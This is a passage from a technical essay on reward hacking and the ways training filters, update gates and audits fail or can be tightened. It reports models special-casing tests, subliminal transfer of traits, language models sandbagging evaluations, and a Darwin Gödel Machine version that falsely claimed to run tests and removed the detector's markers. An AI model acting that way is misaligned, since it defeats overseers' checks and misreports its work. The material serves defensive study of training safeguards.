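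Azarbal and colleagues attribute the increase to the reasoning that precedes each program. The system prompt had led the model to think about the tests, and the filter checked only the final code. In half of the kept examples, the model mentions the test cases. In 32% it says it intends to pass them, and in 20% it notes that one test is wrong. In one example, the model considers adding a condition to satisfy a wrong test before writing the correct function. Training on these examples without the system prompt teaches the model to reason this way unprompted, and on a new problem the same reasoning can lead to a hack.

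Perfect screening during reinforcement learning failed in a similar way, because correct programs that also overwrote the tests stayed in the update. Those programs carried out the unwanted act, whereas the outputs here contain only unwanted reasoning that the model didn't act on.

Another possibility is that the examples carry a hidden signal that only a model like GPT-4o-mini can pick up. To test this, the researchers trained other OpenAI models on the same data. Hacking rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which hacked often to begin with. But in every model it ended higher than after standard training, and a purely model-specific signal wouldn't produce that difference in all of them. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, so a hidden signal may still have contributed there.

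The opposite results for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 fit the explanation based on reasoning. A model that seldom thinks about special-casing learns from the reasoning to consider it, while a model that already often special-cases learns more from the honest endings than from the reasoning.

The most informative test not yet run is to train on the programs alone, with the reasoning deleted. If hacking still rose, the reasoning couldn't be the cause. Azarbal agreed with readers that this test would be valuable. In the discussion of the same post, one reader also objected that the training and test data differed because the researchers had filtered only the training outputs. That is true of any filtered training, so it limits what "perfect labels" can guarantee more than it undermines the result. The evidence comes from 146 examples of one task, plus a multiple-choice version that needed no judge. The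 researchers consider it almost certain that this mechanism is not why leading models hack today.

### Recontextualization as a remedy

If removing a prompt that encourages cheating makes a model cheat more, the opposite change might make it cheat less. Azarbal and colleagues proposed this in December 2025 and called it recontextualization. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) describes the method as generating answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then training on them under a prompt that permits it.

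The first change reduces the number of cheats that reach the filter. In the earlier example, if a prompt discouraging cheating lowered the share of cheats from 5% to 1% and left correct answers at 1%, cheats would make up 9% of the kept data instead of a third. The second change trains the model to associate honest work with a prompt that would allow cheating. Neither change improves the check, so a kind of cheat that always passes will still pass whenever the model produces it.

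The method has two theoretical drawbacks. The model no longer trains on its own response to the prompt it sees, so the update is no longer equivalent to a policy gradient and may push the model towards text that it would rarely have written under the permissive prompt. The method also rewards the model for answers that ignore part of their prompt, which could weaken its obedience to legitimate instructions.

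Inoculation prompting, a related way of changing prompts, adds a request for the misbehaviour during training and removes the request afterwards, so that the model connects cheating with being asked for it. In *Countdown-Code*, this nearly eliminated hacking at test time but also suppressed honest success early in training. Honest success later recovered only partly, whereas it kept improving under a penalty for detected hacks. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* cites Wong and colleagues as finding that inoculation prompting only partly protects against reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

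The misbehaviour can also return. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts bring it back more strongly when they put the model into an internal state close to its state during training. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models that had learned to write insecure code for users with an educational purpose. They appeared aligned in standard tests but gave misaligned answers an average of 7.1% of the time under a prompt with an educational framing.

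Recontextualization may be less prone to this problem because it trains the model to behave well under the permissive prompt, while inoculation leaves that prompt as a trigger for cheating. But if many cheats pass the check, recontextualization also trains the model to cheat under that prompt.

### Traits that a content filter can't see

A filter on reasoning would remove examples that discuss the tests, but readers cannot detect some influences in the examples. Cloud and colleagues described the best-known case in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. A teacher model receives a system prompt such as "You love owls" and then continues lists of random numbers. A filter discards every output that contains anything other than numbers. A student model, identical to the teacher before the prompt, trains on the remaining outputs and afterwards names owls as its favourite animal more often.

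Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, independently replicated the effect in Qwen2.5-7B and more weakly in Gemma3-4B, but found hardly any effect in Ministral-8B. The largest effects were for politicians. A Qwen student trained on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a student trained on ordinary numbers. For a few animals, including dogs and elephants, the preference fell instead.

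A simple classifier trained to separate one biased teacher's sequences from ordinary ones achieved an AUC of 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. A better classifier might do more, but the signal can be concentrated in very few tokens. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) measured how much more likely each token becomes under the teacher's biased prompt than under a neutral one. Five tokens per sequence accounted for about 67% of the total difference when the bias was a love of owls and 71% when it was a tendency to give malicious answers.

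Removing the visible carrier does not always help either. *A balloon effect* (2026) fixed every number in advance, so the teachers could vary only details such as commas, spacing and length. Two teachers with different preferences then gave identical answers in 92% to 93% of cases, yet their students still differed, in the opposite direction to before. Banning certain features of the output did reduce the transfer.

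### The dispute over LoRA

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning depends on training with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the model's weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. The addition's rank determines how many independent directions it can use. They found the strongest effects at intermediate ranks and none when they trained all the weights. The student also had to see the same system prompt in training and testing. At one rank, a student named wolves 50.4% of the time with the matching prompt and 12.9% with an empty one, compared with 8.9% before training.

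Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, dispute part of this. When they tuned the learning rate (the size of each training step) separately for each rank, the peak at intermediate ranks disappeared, and transfer declined steadily as rank increased. After training on 25,800 number sequences, a student with a rank-1 adapter named cats 87% of the time, while one with all its weights trained did so 3% of the time.

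Feng and colleagues then restored the effect at high ranks by adding a penalty on large weight changes or using more distinct examples. They conclude that the cause is regularization, meaning anything that limits how freely a model can fit its data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) also found the effect at rank 256, and some sign of it in students whose weights were all trained.

Both sides agree that full fine-tuning on a modest set of numbers transfers little or nothing. This gives trainers only limited reassurance, because LoRA, weight penalties and large datasets are all common. Adding more data, the usual remedy for noisy examples, makes the transfer problem worse.

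A shared starting model matters more than any of these choices. Cloud and colleagues held that transfer through numbers requires one, and later work has found only weak transfer between different models. Transfer between models does occur in a variant that uses ordinary written answers, but follow-up studies attribute this to subtle traces of the preference that a careful reader can often find. Rejection sampling usually meets the condition because the model trains on its own outputs. But a model sampled under its ordinary prompt has no new trait to pass to itself, so the risk arises when the outputs come from a different prompt or from a version that earlier training has already taught to cheat.

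Number lists also differ greatly from real training data. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) used more realistic data, records of agents using tools. Its filter removed 84%, 39% and 68% of the biased teacher's records in three settings, but unsafe behaviour still reached the students. With larger models, the filter removed much less, and the behaviour still transferred. Repeating the process may not remove a trait quickly either. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), each student became the teacher of the next, and traits that reached the first student weakened only slowly. Random misses in the contamination example, by contrast, fall roughly tenfold per round.

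### What a filter on examples can guarantee

An exact check guarantees that every example kept in the dataset passes it. This guarantee would extend to the model's outputs if the model matched the filtered distribution perfectly and users gave it only the training prompts, but neither condition holds in practice.

A clean dataset can still make a large difference. *Countdown-Code* removed all the cheats before the imitation stage, and hacking then stayed near zero throughout the later reinforcement learning, even though the tests used as the reward still had the same loophole. Honest success reached about 78%, the highest of any condition in the paper. The filter required an exact check of each solution, but only once and on a fixed set of examples, which is less work than checking every attempt during reinforcement learning.

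That filter worked on data from a teacher that had not been told to cheat. If the teacher was told to cheat, or has already learned to, checking only the final answers is not enough. It is safer to generate new examples with an ordinary prompt and an earlier checkpoint, and to check the reasoning as well as the answers. If only the cheating model can solve the tasks, training a student from a different starting model should block most of the hidden transfer, but the student can still learn from any suspect reasoning left in the text.

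## Accepting or rejecting whole updates

Clean training data doesn't guarantee a well-behaved model, so a trainer can also test each updated model against the old one before keeping it. This test can reveal harm that checks on single attempts would miss, but the trainer has to accept or reject the whole update based on a noisy score.

### The 55% rule

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe three processes that run in parallel:

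- The best network so far plays 25,000 games against itself per iteration.
- An optimiser trains a network on the most recent 500,000 games and saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps.
- An evaluator plays 400 games between each checkpoint and the best network. If the checkpoint wins more than 55% of them, it becomes the best network and generates the next games.

The margin is there "to avoid selecting on noise alone". A checkpoint needs at least 221 wins in 400 games to pass. A checkpoint exactly as strong as the best network wins 200 games on average, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 10, so it passes about 2% of the time.

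The table gives the chance of passing this gate and each of two looser ones that later projects used. The last column is calculated assuming 500 games without draws.

| True win rate against the old network | AlphaGo Zero: more than 55% of 400 games | KataGo: at least 100 of 200 games | Leela Chess Zero: at least 43% of 500 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | under 0.01% | 9% | 83% |
| 48% | 0.2% | 31% | 99% |
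| 50% | 2% | 53% | 99.9% |
| 52% | 11% | 74% | over 99.9% |
| 55% | 48% | 93% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 98% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

AlphaGo Zero's gate, which has a 55% cut-off, almost never accepts a weaker network, but it also rejects about nine in ten networks with a true win rate of 52%. Playing more games with the same cut-off would reject even more of them. With 1,600 games, a 52% network passes less than 1% of the time, because its measured win rate is more reliably below 55%. To accept such networks 98% of the time and networks equal to the current one only 2% of the time, the trainer would need a cut-off of 51% and about 10,500 games per check.

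AlphaGo Zero keeps the small gains that its gate blocks, because the optimiser continues from a rejected checkpoint even though that checkpoint can't generate self-play games. Suppose that each checkpoint beats the one before it 52% of the time and that the gains add up as the Elo rating system assumes. The third checkpoint then beats the old best network 56% of the time and has a 64% chance of passing the gate. A trainer who returned to the old parameters after every rejection would lose each blocked gain and have to find it again.

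As with promotion thresholds for tasks, repeated checks let some checkpoints pass by luck. Among 34 checkpoints no better than the best network, there is an even chance that at least one passes. This does little harm in AlphaGo Zero, since an equally strong network generates equally good games.

The number of games can depend on the results so far. *Improved Reinforcement Learning with Curriculum* (2019) stops a match as soon as a 95% confidence interval for the win rate lies entirely above or below one half, and keeps the old network if the interval becomes narrower than 0.1 first. One-sided matches end quickly under this rule, but an equally strong new network gets many chances to pass by luck, so the real confidence is below 95%, as the paper acknowledges.

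A gate can also test something other than what the optimiser trains for. *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (2022) trained a Go network to win by as many points as possible, but promoted a new version only if it won at least 55% of 400 games, regardless of margin. A version that raised its average score by taking risks that lost games would fail this gate.

### What happened when projects loosened the gate

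AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, had no such gate. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) describe updating a single network continually and always using its latest version to generate the games. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) point out in *ELF OpenGo* that this greatly simplifies the system and allows each new version to be used immediately.

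AlphaZero took eight hours to reach the strength of the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, and later won 60 of 100 games against it. Neither result isolates the effect of the gate. AlphaZero generated its games on 5,000 specialised processors, and Tian and colleagues note that a proper comparison isn't possible because AlphaGo Zero's hardware use isn't fully known.

ELF OpenGo, Tian and colleagues' open-source version of AlphaZero, largely followed the original training process and also reached superhuman strength. But its strength against other models varied widely during training, even after they lowered the learning rate. A tournament among saved versions showed a loss of skill between steps 300,000 and 400,000, which didn't show up in ratings based only on matches between consecutive versions. They chose their final model by comparing versions with each other, and took the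 one from step 1.29 million of 1.5 million. This in effect moved selection from the training loop to the end of the run, where it can't slow learning.

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) kept a less strict gate for KataGo, in which a new network had to win only half of 200 games against the current one. KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo with about one fiftieth of the computation, but this was due to many other changes. A guide to KataGo's software lists the gate as optional.

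Linscott (2018), in *Promoting up to -50 ELO matches now*, announced that Leela Chess Zero, an open chess program developed by volunteers, would replace its 55% rule with one that accepted any network measured at no more than 50 Elo points below the last. A deficit of 50 points corresponds to scoring about 43% against the last network. Linscott called the new rule basically "always-promote" with a safeguard against large regressions.

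Supporters argued that a network learns faster when it soon plays out the moves it has just trained on, and that a small loss of strength can lead to a larger gain. A network with a serious bug would still fail. One opponent, Lyudmil Antonov, pointed to three slumps on the project's progress chart after the change and estimated that recovering from them had taken about 30 networks. Another participant replied that network 92 had beaten network 83, the highest-rated network before it. A volunteer then tested network 94 against network 83 and found it about 40 points weaker after 64 games. Nobody ran the two rules side by side, so the dispute remained unsettled.

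The new rule had a clear weakness because it compared each network only with the one before. One participant noted that the project had rejected a network at −56 points but accepted three others at −46, −28 and −18, which add up to −92. After ten accepted losses of 40 points each, a network would score only about 9% against the original version. Also testing each candidate against an older reference version would prevent this.

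Even the 55% rule can accept versions that are no better overall when playing strength isn't a single quantity. In *LZ's progression*, a Go player writing as Uberdude imagined three versions of another open program, Leela Zero, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each more than 55% of the time. Training could select them in turn, and the rating would keep rising without any real improvement. Matches against several earlier versions would reveal the cycle.

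### How selection inflates a score

Michel Van den Bergh, a participant in the Leela Chess discussion, described how developers can mistake luck for progress. If every new network is exactly as strong as the last, about half of the matches still show a gain. If developers keep only the winning networks and add up their measured gains, the total rises steadily even though the program hasn't improved.

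A stricter gate accepts fewer networks that pass by luck, but it overstates the gain from each one more. Under AlphaGo Zero's rule, an accepted network must have won at least 55.25% of its games, a gain of 37 Elo points. Twenty lucky acceptances would therefore add more than 730 points to a chart based on those matches. The trainer can avoid this by measuring progress in games that play no part in the decision to accept a network.

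Go programs can always play new games, but trainers of language models often reuse a fixed set of problems. Suppose 20 versions of a model can each solve 40% of all problems of some kind, and are all tested on the same 500. If the versions succeed independently of one another, their scores vary with a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points, and the best of the 20 scores about 44% on average. On new problems, that version would average 40%. Real versions of one model tend to solve the same problems, so the best score would usually be inflated by less.

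Scores can become much more inflated when each new version builds on earlier scores. For example, 100 sets of random answers to a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions will each score about 50%, some slightly above and some slightly below. Someone who sees the exact scores can reverse every answer in the sets that scored below half, then take a majority vote across all 100 sets. The vote will get about 60% of the test questions right, but only about 50% of new ones. Training that repeatedly keeps changes that raise the score can exploit a test set in the same way, even if nobody intends it.

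### The Ladder and Thresholdout

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a remedy for machine-learning competitions, where entrants submit models repeatedly and see their scores on a hidden test set. Their method publishes a new score only when a submission clearly beats the best one so far. If S_t is the test accuracy of submission t and R_t the published score, the rule is

R_t = S_t rounded to the nearest multiple of η, if S_t > R_(t−1) + η; otherwise R_t = R_(t−1)

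where η is the smallest improvement that counts.

With η at 3 percentage points, the first set of random answers might score 50%, which the rule rounds to 51%. A later set then has to score above 54% to change the published result, and only about 1 in 200 random sets does. For nearly all the others, the entrant learns only that the set didn't change the published result, so they can't tell which sets scored above 50% and which scored below.

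Blum and Hardt prove that, with a suitable η, the published score probably stays close to the true accuracy of the best submission so far, even if entrants base each submission on earlier results. For k submissions and n test examples, the error is at most of the order of the cube root of log(kn)/n. With 1,000 examples, going from 100 submissions to 10,000 raises this bound by only about 12%. If the organisers publish exact scores instead, the majority-vote attack produces an error that grows with √(k/n) until it nears its maximum, so the same increase in submissions can multiply the error by up to ten.

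*The Reusable Holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) introduces Thresholdout, a method for answering questions from an analyst who can see a training set but not a second set, the holdout. For each question, such as how accurate a model is, Thresholdout computes the answer on both sets. If the answers differ by less than a threshold with random noise added, it returns the training answer, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout answer with some noise.

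With a threshold of about 4 points, an analyst whose model scores 72% on the training set and 71% on the holdout would get the answer 72%. If the holdout score were 60%, the analyst would get an answer near 60%, which warns of overfitting (fitting the accidents of particular examples). The method allows a limited number of these warnings. It guarantees that the answers will probably remain accurate for a number of questions that can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, provided that the number of warnings grows no faster than roughly the square of that size.

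A trainer can use either method as a gate on updates, but neither removes the trade-off in the 55% rule. A Ladder with a step of 3 points does not raise the published score for a real improvement of 2 points, so if the trainer discards every version that fails to raise that score, a series of such improvements never accumulates. Both guarantees also require that the test examples be a random sample of the cases that matter and that the trainer learn nothing about them except through the method.

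Methods such as the Ladder protect against high scores that arise by chance, but they don't correct a bad measure. A model that has learned to overwrite its tests will also pass on fresh problems with the same loophole. The Ladder would publish its high score, which is an accurate estimate of the wrong quantity.

### Forecasting what an experience will teach

A trainer can apply the same kind of test to a single experience by asking what policy would result from learning from it. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tried this on agents in simple simulated worlds. These agents record each step as a transition, which contains the situation, action, reward and next situation. They store transitions in a replay buffer and train repeatedly on samples from it, so one bad transition can influence many updates.

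The agent has a reward model, which predicts the immediate reward for an action, and a value function, which predicts the total reward that will follow it. Both start with training on transitions that contain no hacking. The method then treats each new transition as follows:

1. It compares the reward with the reward model's prediction. If the two nearly agree, it stores the transition without further checks.
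2. Otherwise it makes two temporary copies of the agent. It trains one on the existing buffer and the other on the buffer plus the new transition, for the same number of updates.
3. It runs both resulting policies from the same starting situations and scores them with the agent's current reward model and value function, which stay fixed during the comparison.
4. If the policy that learned from the transition scores at least as well as the other, the transition enters the buffer. If it scores worse, the method discards the transition and restarts the episode.

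The score of a run of n steps is

r̂_0 + γ r̂_1 + … + γ^(n−1) r̂_(n−1) + γ^n Q

where r̂_t is the predicted reward at step t, Q is the predicted value of what follows, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

In a task called Box Moving, the agent should push a box upwards, but one cell near the bottom gives a false reward of 5, and collecting it repeatedly moves the box down. The reward model was trained on a version of the task without the false reward and is then kept fixed. The copy of the agent that learns from the new transition goes after the false reward. The reward model gives no credit for that reward and scores only the box's movement in the wrong direction, so the transition fails the check. In a variant where the agent can collect the extra reward while still moving the box up, the method accepted every transition.

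Opryshko and colleagues tested four such grid worlds and three simulated robots.

| Environment | What produces undeserved reward |
|---|---|
| Box Moving | A cell pays +5, but using it repeatedly moves the box down |
| Absent Supervisor | A forbidden shortcut costs nothing when no supervisor is present, which is half the time |
| Tomato Watering | A bucket makes every tomato look watered |
| Rocks and Diamonds | A switch changes the reward for delivering a rock from −1 to +10 |
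| Reacher (robot arm) | Holding the arm in a small region for 15 steps pays +50 |
| Ant (four-legged robot) | Hitting the ground hard while moving fast triggers a faulty sensor |
| HalfCheetah (running robot) | Running fast with the front close to the ground triggers a faulty sensor |

Agents trained without the method learned to hack the reward. With it, final true performance in all seven environments, averaged over ten runs, was comparable to that of an agent trained directly on the true reward. In Tomato Watering, however, the researchers gave the method a simulator that knew which tomatoes were really watered. Most of the other tests also used the real environment to simulate the two policies. The researchers tried a learned simulator only in Box Moving, where it worked equally well.

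#### What the gate adds

Opryshko and colleagues also removed the gate to test whether the result came mainly from having a good reward model. The agent now accepted every transition but learned from the reward model's predictions. They froze the reward model after its initial training because it would otherwise have learned to predict the false rewards too.

This simpler agent matched the one trained on the true reward in five of the seven environments. In Absent Supervisor, its true performance collapsed, and nine of ten runs ended below the worst run trained on the true reward. It also hacked in Tomato Watering, but that comparison isn't fair because only the gated agent had the accurate simulator. In one run of Ant, the policy exploited errors in the frozen model, and its predicted reward rose far above any reward it could achieve. The gate therefore matters most when the initial data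 leave the reward model with exploitable errors.

#### Why one step is too short

A version that uses less compute compares the policy before and after a single update, but it didn't reliably prevent hacking. One update hardly changes what the agent does, so the two scores are nearly equal and the transition is accepted. The behaviour changes only after the value function starts to assign a high value to the hack. By then, the value function and the reward model have both learned from the same transitions and give the result high scores.

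Training the copies for many updates gives the hack time to show in one policy while the scoring models still reflect the old values. In Box Moving, training them for too few updates slowed the spread of hacking but didn't stop it. The comparison also needs two trained copies, because when Opryshko and colleagues at first compared one trained copy with the current policy, the copy sometimes won only because it had trained for longer.

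This means each check takes a lot of computation. With the settings listed for the grid worlds, a check takes 10,000 updates and 1,200 simulated steps. The method checks only transitions with a surprising reward, so total training time on the robot tasks rose by a factor of only 1.8 to 4.2. Discarding all such transitions without checking them would take much less computation, but in Box Moving it also removed useful information and kept the agent from reaching the best policy.

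#### Why discarding beat punishing

Opryshko and colleagues also tried storing each rejected transition with a large negative reward, but discarding it worked better. By contrast, when a monitor judged language models, penalties often suppressed hacking better than screening did.

This happens because punished transitions stay in the buffer, and both policy copies used for the gate's forecast train on them. When the agent later meets a similar hack, the copy meant to show the hack's effect has already learned to avoid it. The two copies then behave alike and score about the same, so the gate accepts the new hack with its full reward.

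#### What the guarantee covers

If the score is always within ε of a policy's true return, accepting a transition can make the forecast policy worse by at most 2ε, and the method never rejects one that would improve it by more than 2ε. The bound on ε depends on errors in the reward model and the value function. With γ = 0.95 and runs of 30 steps, as in the grid worlds, an error of 0.1 in each predicted reward and of 2 in the final value gives

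ε ≤ 15.7 × 0.1 + 0.215 × 2 = 2.0

The method is then guaranteed to reject a transition only if it lowers the true return by more than 4.0. The researchers expect the real margin to be smaller, because both policies face the same scoring errors, which largely cancel. But the guarantee covers one transition at a time, so many small losses could add up, as they can under Leela Chess Zero's rule.

Without the initial data, the agent hacked as much as an ordinary one. In Box Moving, 300 training steps on safe data were enough to prevent hacking in every run. Rejection became less reliable when the later environment looked different, even if the only difference was that the screen showed ten supervisors instead of one.

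The method also can't correct a reward that is wrong from the start. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an agent circled to collect boosts instead of following the course. If the reward model has learned that boosts are valuable, it gives a high score to a policy that collects more of them.

### Agents that edit their own code

Some agents change the program around a language model instead of the model's parameters. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues introduced in 2025, starts with a simple coding agent that can edit its own source code, including its tools and how it plans its work. Each edited version attempts a set of programming tasks. Versions that still function enter an archive, and the system chooses higher-scoring ones more often as starting points for further edits.

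Over 80 rounds, the Darwin Gödel Machine raised the share of tasks it solved from 20% to 50% on a selection from SWE-bench and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a test with several programming languages. The best agent's ancestors included versions that scored lower than their parents. A gate that kept only improvements would have rejected those versions, which supports the case that Leela Chess Zero's volunteers made for accepting small losses. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a related system from October 2025, goes further and judges a version by how well its descendants perform, because a version's own score is a poor guide to how much its descendants will improve.

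An agent that can edit its own program may also be able to edit part of the test used to score it. Zhang and colleagues noticed that some versions of their system claimed to have run unit tests and wrote false records of the results. They asked the system to reduce these false claims and scored it with a detector that relied on special markers in the record of tool use. One version removed the code that wrote the markers, although its instructions forbade this. It got a perfect score because the detector could no longer catch the false claims it was still making.

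The researchers could trace the change because the archive keeps every version and its parent. To prevent such changes, the trainer has to record tool use in a separate program that the agent can't edit, and treat a missing record as a failure. Otherwise the easiest way to pass the gate is to delete the evidence, as Composer avoided negative rewards by making invalid tool calls.

### Organisms that stopped replicating during the test

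A system can also defeat a test it can't edit by behaving differently during the test. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes an early example from Avida, a simulated world in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for processing time.

Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, wanted to study how its digital organisms cope with harmful mutations, without the added effect of faster replication. After each mutation, the system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates in the main population stayed constant for a while, then began to rise.

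The test environment always supplied the same inputs, whereas the main one supplied random ones. The organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received the test inputs, so they passed the test and then replicated quickly in the main population. This didn't require them to understand the test, because the only fast-replicating mutants that survived it were those that happened to stop in response to its inputs.

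Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment. This helped, but replication rates still rose, because organisms now performed the tasks that sped up their replication only some of the time. An organism that did so half the time had a 50% chance of passing a single test. Five independent tests would cut that chance to 3%. But an organism that performed the tasks only a tenth of the time would still have a 59% chance of passing all five, though it would gain a smaller advantage afterwards.

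Ofria finally succeeded by measuring replication in the main environment, where he followed each line of descent and removed any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors. Organisms no longer benefited from passing a separate test, because he was measuring the behaviour he wanted to control. Evaluations in 2025 and 2026 found that some language models also deliberately underperform in constructed tests when their instructions or documents indicate that a high score would lead to further training that removes the tested ability.

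## Testing a gate before training and watching it during the run

Ofria found out how his digital organisms were passing the replication test only after replication rates had begun to rise. A trainer can find many such weaknesses earlier by trying to cheat the gate before training starts. Others appear only as the policy changes, so the trainer also needs records of the run that the gate hasn't filtered.

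### An audit before the run

A pre-run audit takes five steps:

1. List the ways to satisfy or avoid the gate's condition without doing the task. For a coding agent, these include overwriting the tests, submitting nothing, running out of time and making an invalid tool call.
2. Try each one on a few hundred tasks and record how often the gate rewards or excuses it.
3. Sample the starting model on the training tasks, especially the hard ones, and count how often it does each of these things unprompted.
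4. Multiply the two rates by the number of attempts per training step. The result is the number of times per step that the gate would let the behaviour through.
5. Repair the gate where this number is highest, then repeat the audit.

A program can do part of the search for exploits. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes fuzzing a check, which means automatically generating many varied answers to test it. Any answer that the check accepts and a stricter check rejects is a candidate exploit. The paper warns that finding no false positives means only that there were none among the generated cases. A check that rejects 300 independent tries at a trick could still accept that trick about 1% of the time, and those tries don't test for tricks that nobody listed.

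The third step needs a large sample because the behaviour may be rare. Qwen3-4B initially attempted the run_tests() loophole in 0.09% of answers. At that rate, a trainer who sampled 500 answers would have had a 64% chance of seeing no attempts, compared with 3% for a sample of 4,000.

An overall error rate is a poor substitute for this list because it can hide a kind of wrong answer that always passes. If a check accepts a share ρ⁺ of wrong answers and rejects a share ρ⁻ of correct ones, GRPO's signal shrinks by the factor 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, as *Checking the Checkers* (2026) explains. With rates of 5% and 15%, a correct answer earns 0.8 more on average than a wrong one, so training slows but still goes in the right direction. This assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to pass. If one wrong answer in a hundred is of a kind that always passes, that kind adds at most one percentage point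 to the overall error rate, but each such answer earns a reward of 1, which is more than the 0.85 a correct answer earns on average.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested an audit based on the starting model's own attempts at short Python problems, each with about three tests. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem and counted those that passed these tests but failed a larger set of about 100. The counts predicted which problems would reward wrong programs during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

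Undeserved reward did little measurable harm here. The weak tests inflated the reward by 8.4 percentage points, but after 400 steps, a model trained on the larger set solved only 0.2 points more of the held-out problems. The share of wrongly rewarded programs stayed flat or fell in all three models, which had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The models kept making their original errors and did not learn to exploit the tests. An audit like this shows where undeserved reward is available, but not whether a policy will learn to exploit it.

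### Which flaws a policy exploits first

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether the product in the fourth step, which they call exposure, predicts what a policy will exploit. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with a language-model judge as the only source of reward. They collected 14 families of answers that contain no real mathematics, such as meaningless text, bare claims to be correct, and messages addressed to the judge. For each family, they measured how often each judge marked a typical example correct on 471 audit problems.

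The starting model produced only 19 such answers in 174,760 attempts, so Lyu and colleagues raised the rates by briefly training it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by examples from the families. They made three versions of the model, and each family made up 0.3% of the data in one version, 1.2% in another and 4.0% in the third. They then sampled each version to measure how often it produced answers from each family.

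In a smaller follow-up with only two families, the model produced one in 2.13% of its answers and the other in 0.59%. The judge accepted them on 61% and 90% of problems. With 256 attempts per step, the exposures were

256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 = 3.3 and 256 × 0.0059 × 0.90 = 1.4

The policy exploited the first family from step 60, although the judge accepted the second more readily.

In the main experiment, exploitation took hold in 12 of 36 runs. The AUC in the table measures how well each score separated exploited families from unexploited ones in the 24 runs with the four main judges.

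| Score calculated before training | Runs in which it named the first exploited family | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| Acceptance rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Starting frequency alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |

A judge's general accuracy did not predict its safety. A fine-tuned judge graded the policy's ordinary answers with 98% accuracy, compared with 93% for the original model it was tuned from. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs but the original model in only one. The fine-tuned judge accepted two of the families on more than 60% of problems, while the original model accepted them on 13% and 37%.

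All exploitation occurred on hard problems, where an accepted hack earned about 2.6 times as much advantage as on easy ones. To spread, a hack also has to be accepted more often than the policy's ordinary answers. In one run, exposure pointed to a family that the judge accepted 30% of the time, but the judge also accepted 26% of all answers, and the family never spread.

Repairing one flaw may achieve little. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the first family that a policy exploited and repeated the run, another family took over only 10 to 20 steps later than the first had. The trainer should therefore repeat the audit after every repair.

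The evidence covers one small model and families that the researchers already knew about. The timing also doesn't carry over to other settings. In the curve that Lyu and colleagues fitted, exploitation begins at a step roughly inversely proportional to exposure. The run_tests() loophole had an exposure of at most 0.23 in batches of 256, so the curve puts the onset around step 1,300, but Qwen3-4B found the loophole within 80 to 100 steps. Differences in the model, the learning rate and the tasks presumably explain the gap.

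### Predicting when hacking takes over

Exposure compares flaws within one run, where the learning rate and the tasks are the same. Between runs, a hack's starting frequency is a much weaker guide to how quickly it will spread. In the *SimHack* experiments, Deng and colleagues found that a policy with a higher initial hacking rate could take much longer to reach the point where half of its attempts were hacks. They also found that the flaw that is most common at first may not be the one that spreads. When the loophole was the visible example tests, ordinary wrong programs that happened to pass them were fairly common at first and hard-coded answers were much rarer, but the hard-coded answers eventually dominated. This is presumably because hard-coding works on any problem with visible examples, while a wrong program passes only by luck.

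Deng and colleagues' simulator tracks the probabilities that an attempt at each problem is correct, a hack or something else. At each simulated step, it draws attempts from these probabilities, computes their advantages as GRPO would, and adjusts the probabilities for all problems, including those not in the batch. Deng and colleagues use real training runs to estimate how strongly a rewarded attempt on one problem affects the others.

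They fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then predicted when hacking would begin in a 4-billion-parameter model under eight combinations of task order, group size and learning rate. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85. Using five real runs of each combination to predict five others gave an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67, because onset varies so much between runs with the same settings.

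One of the eight combinations had no error under either method. It had a low learning rate, and its runs probably ended before reaching the onset. Deng and colleagues record the last step for such runs. Excluding this combination, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%.

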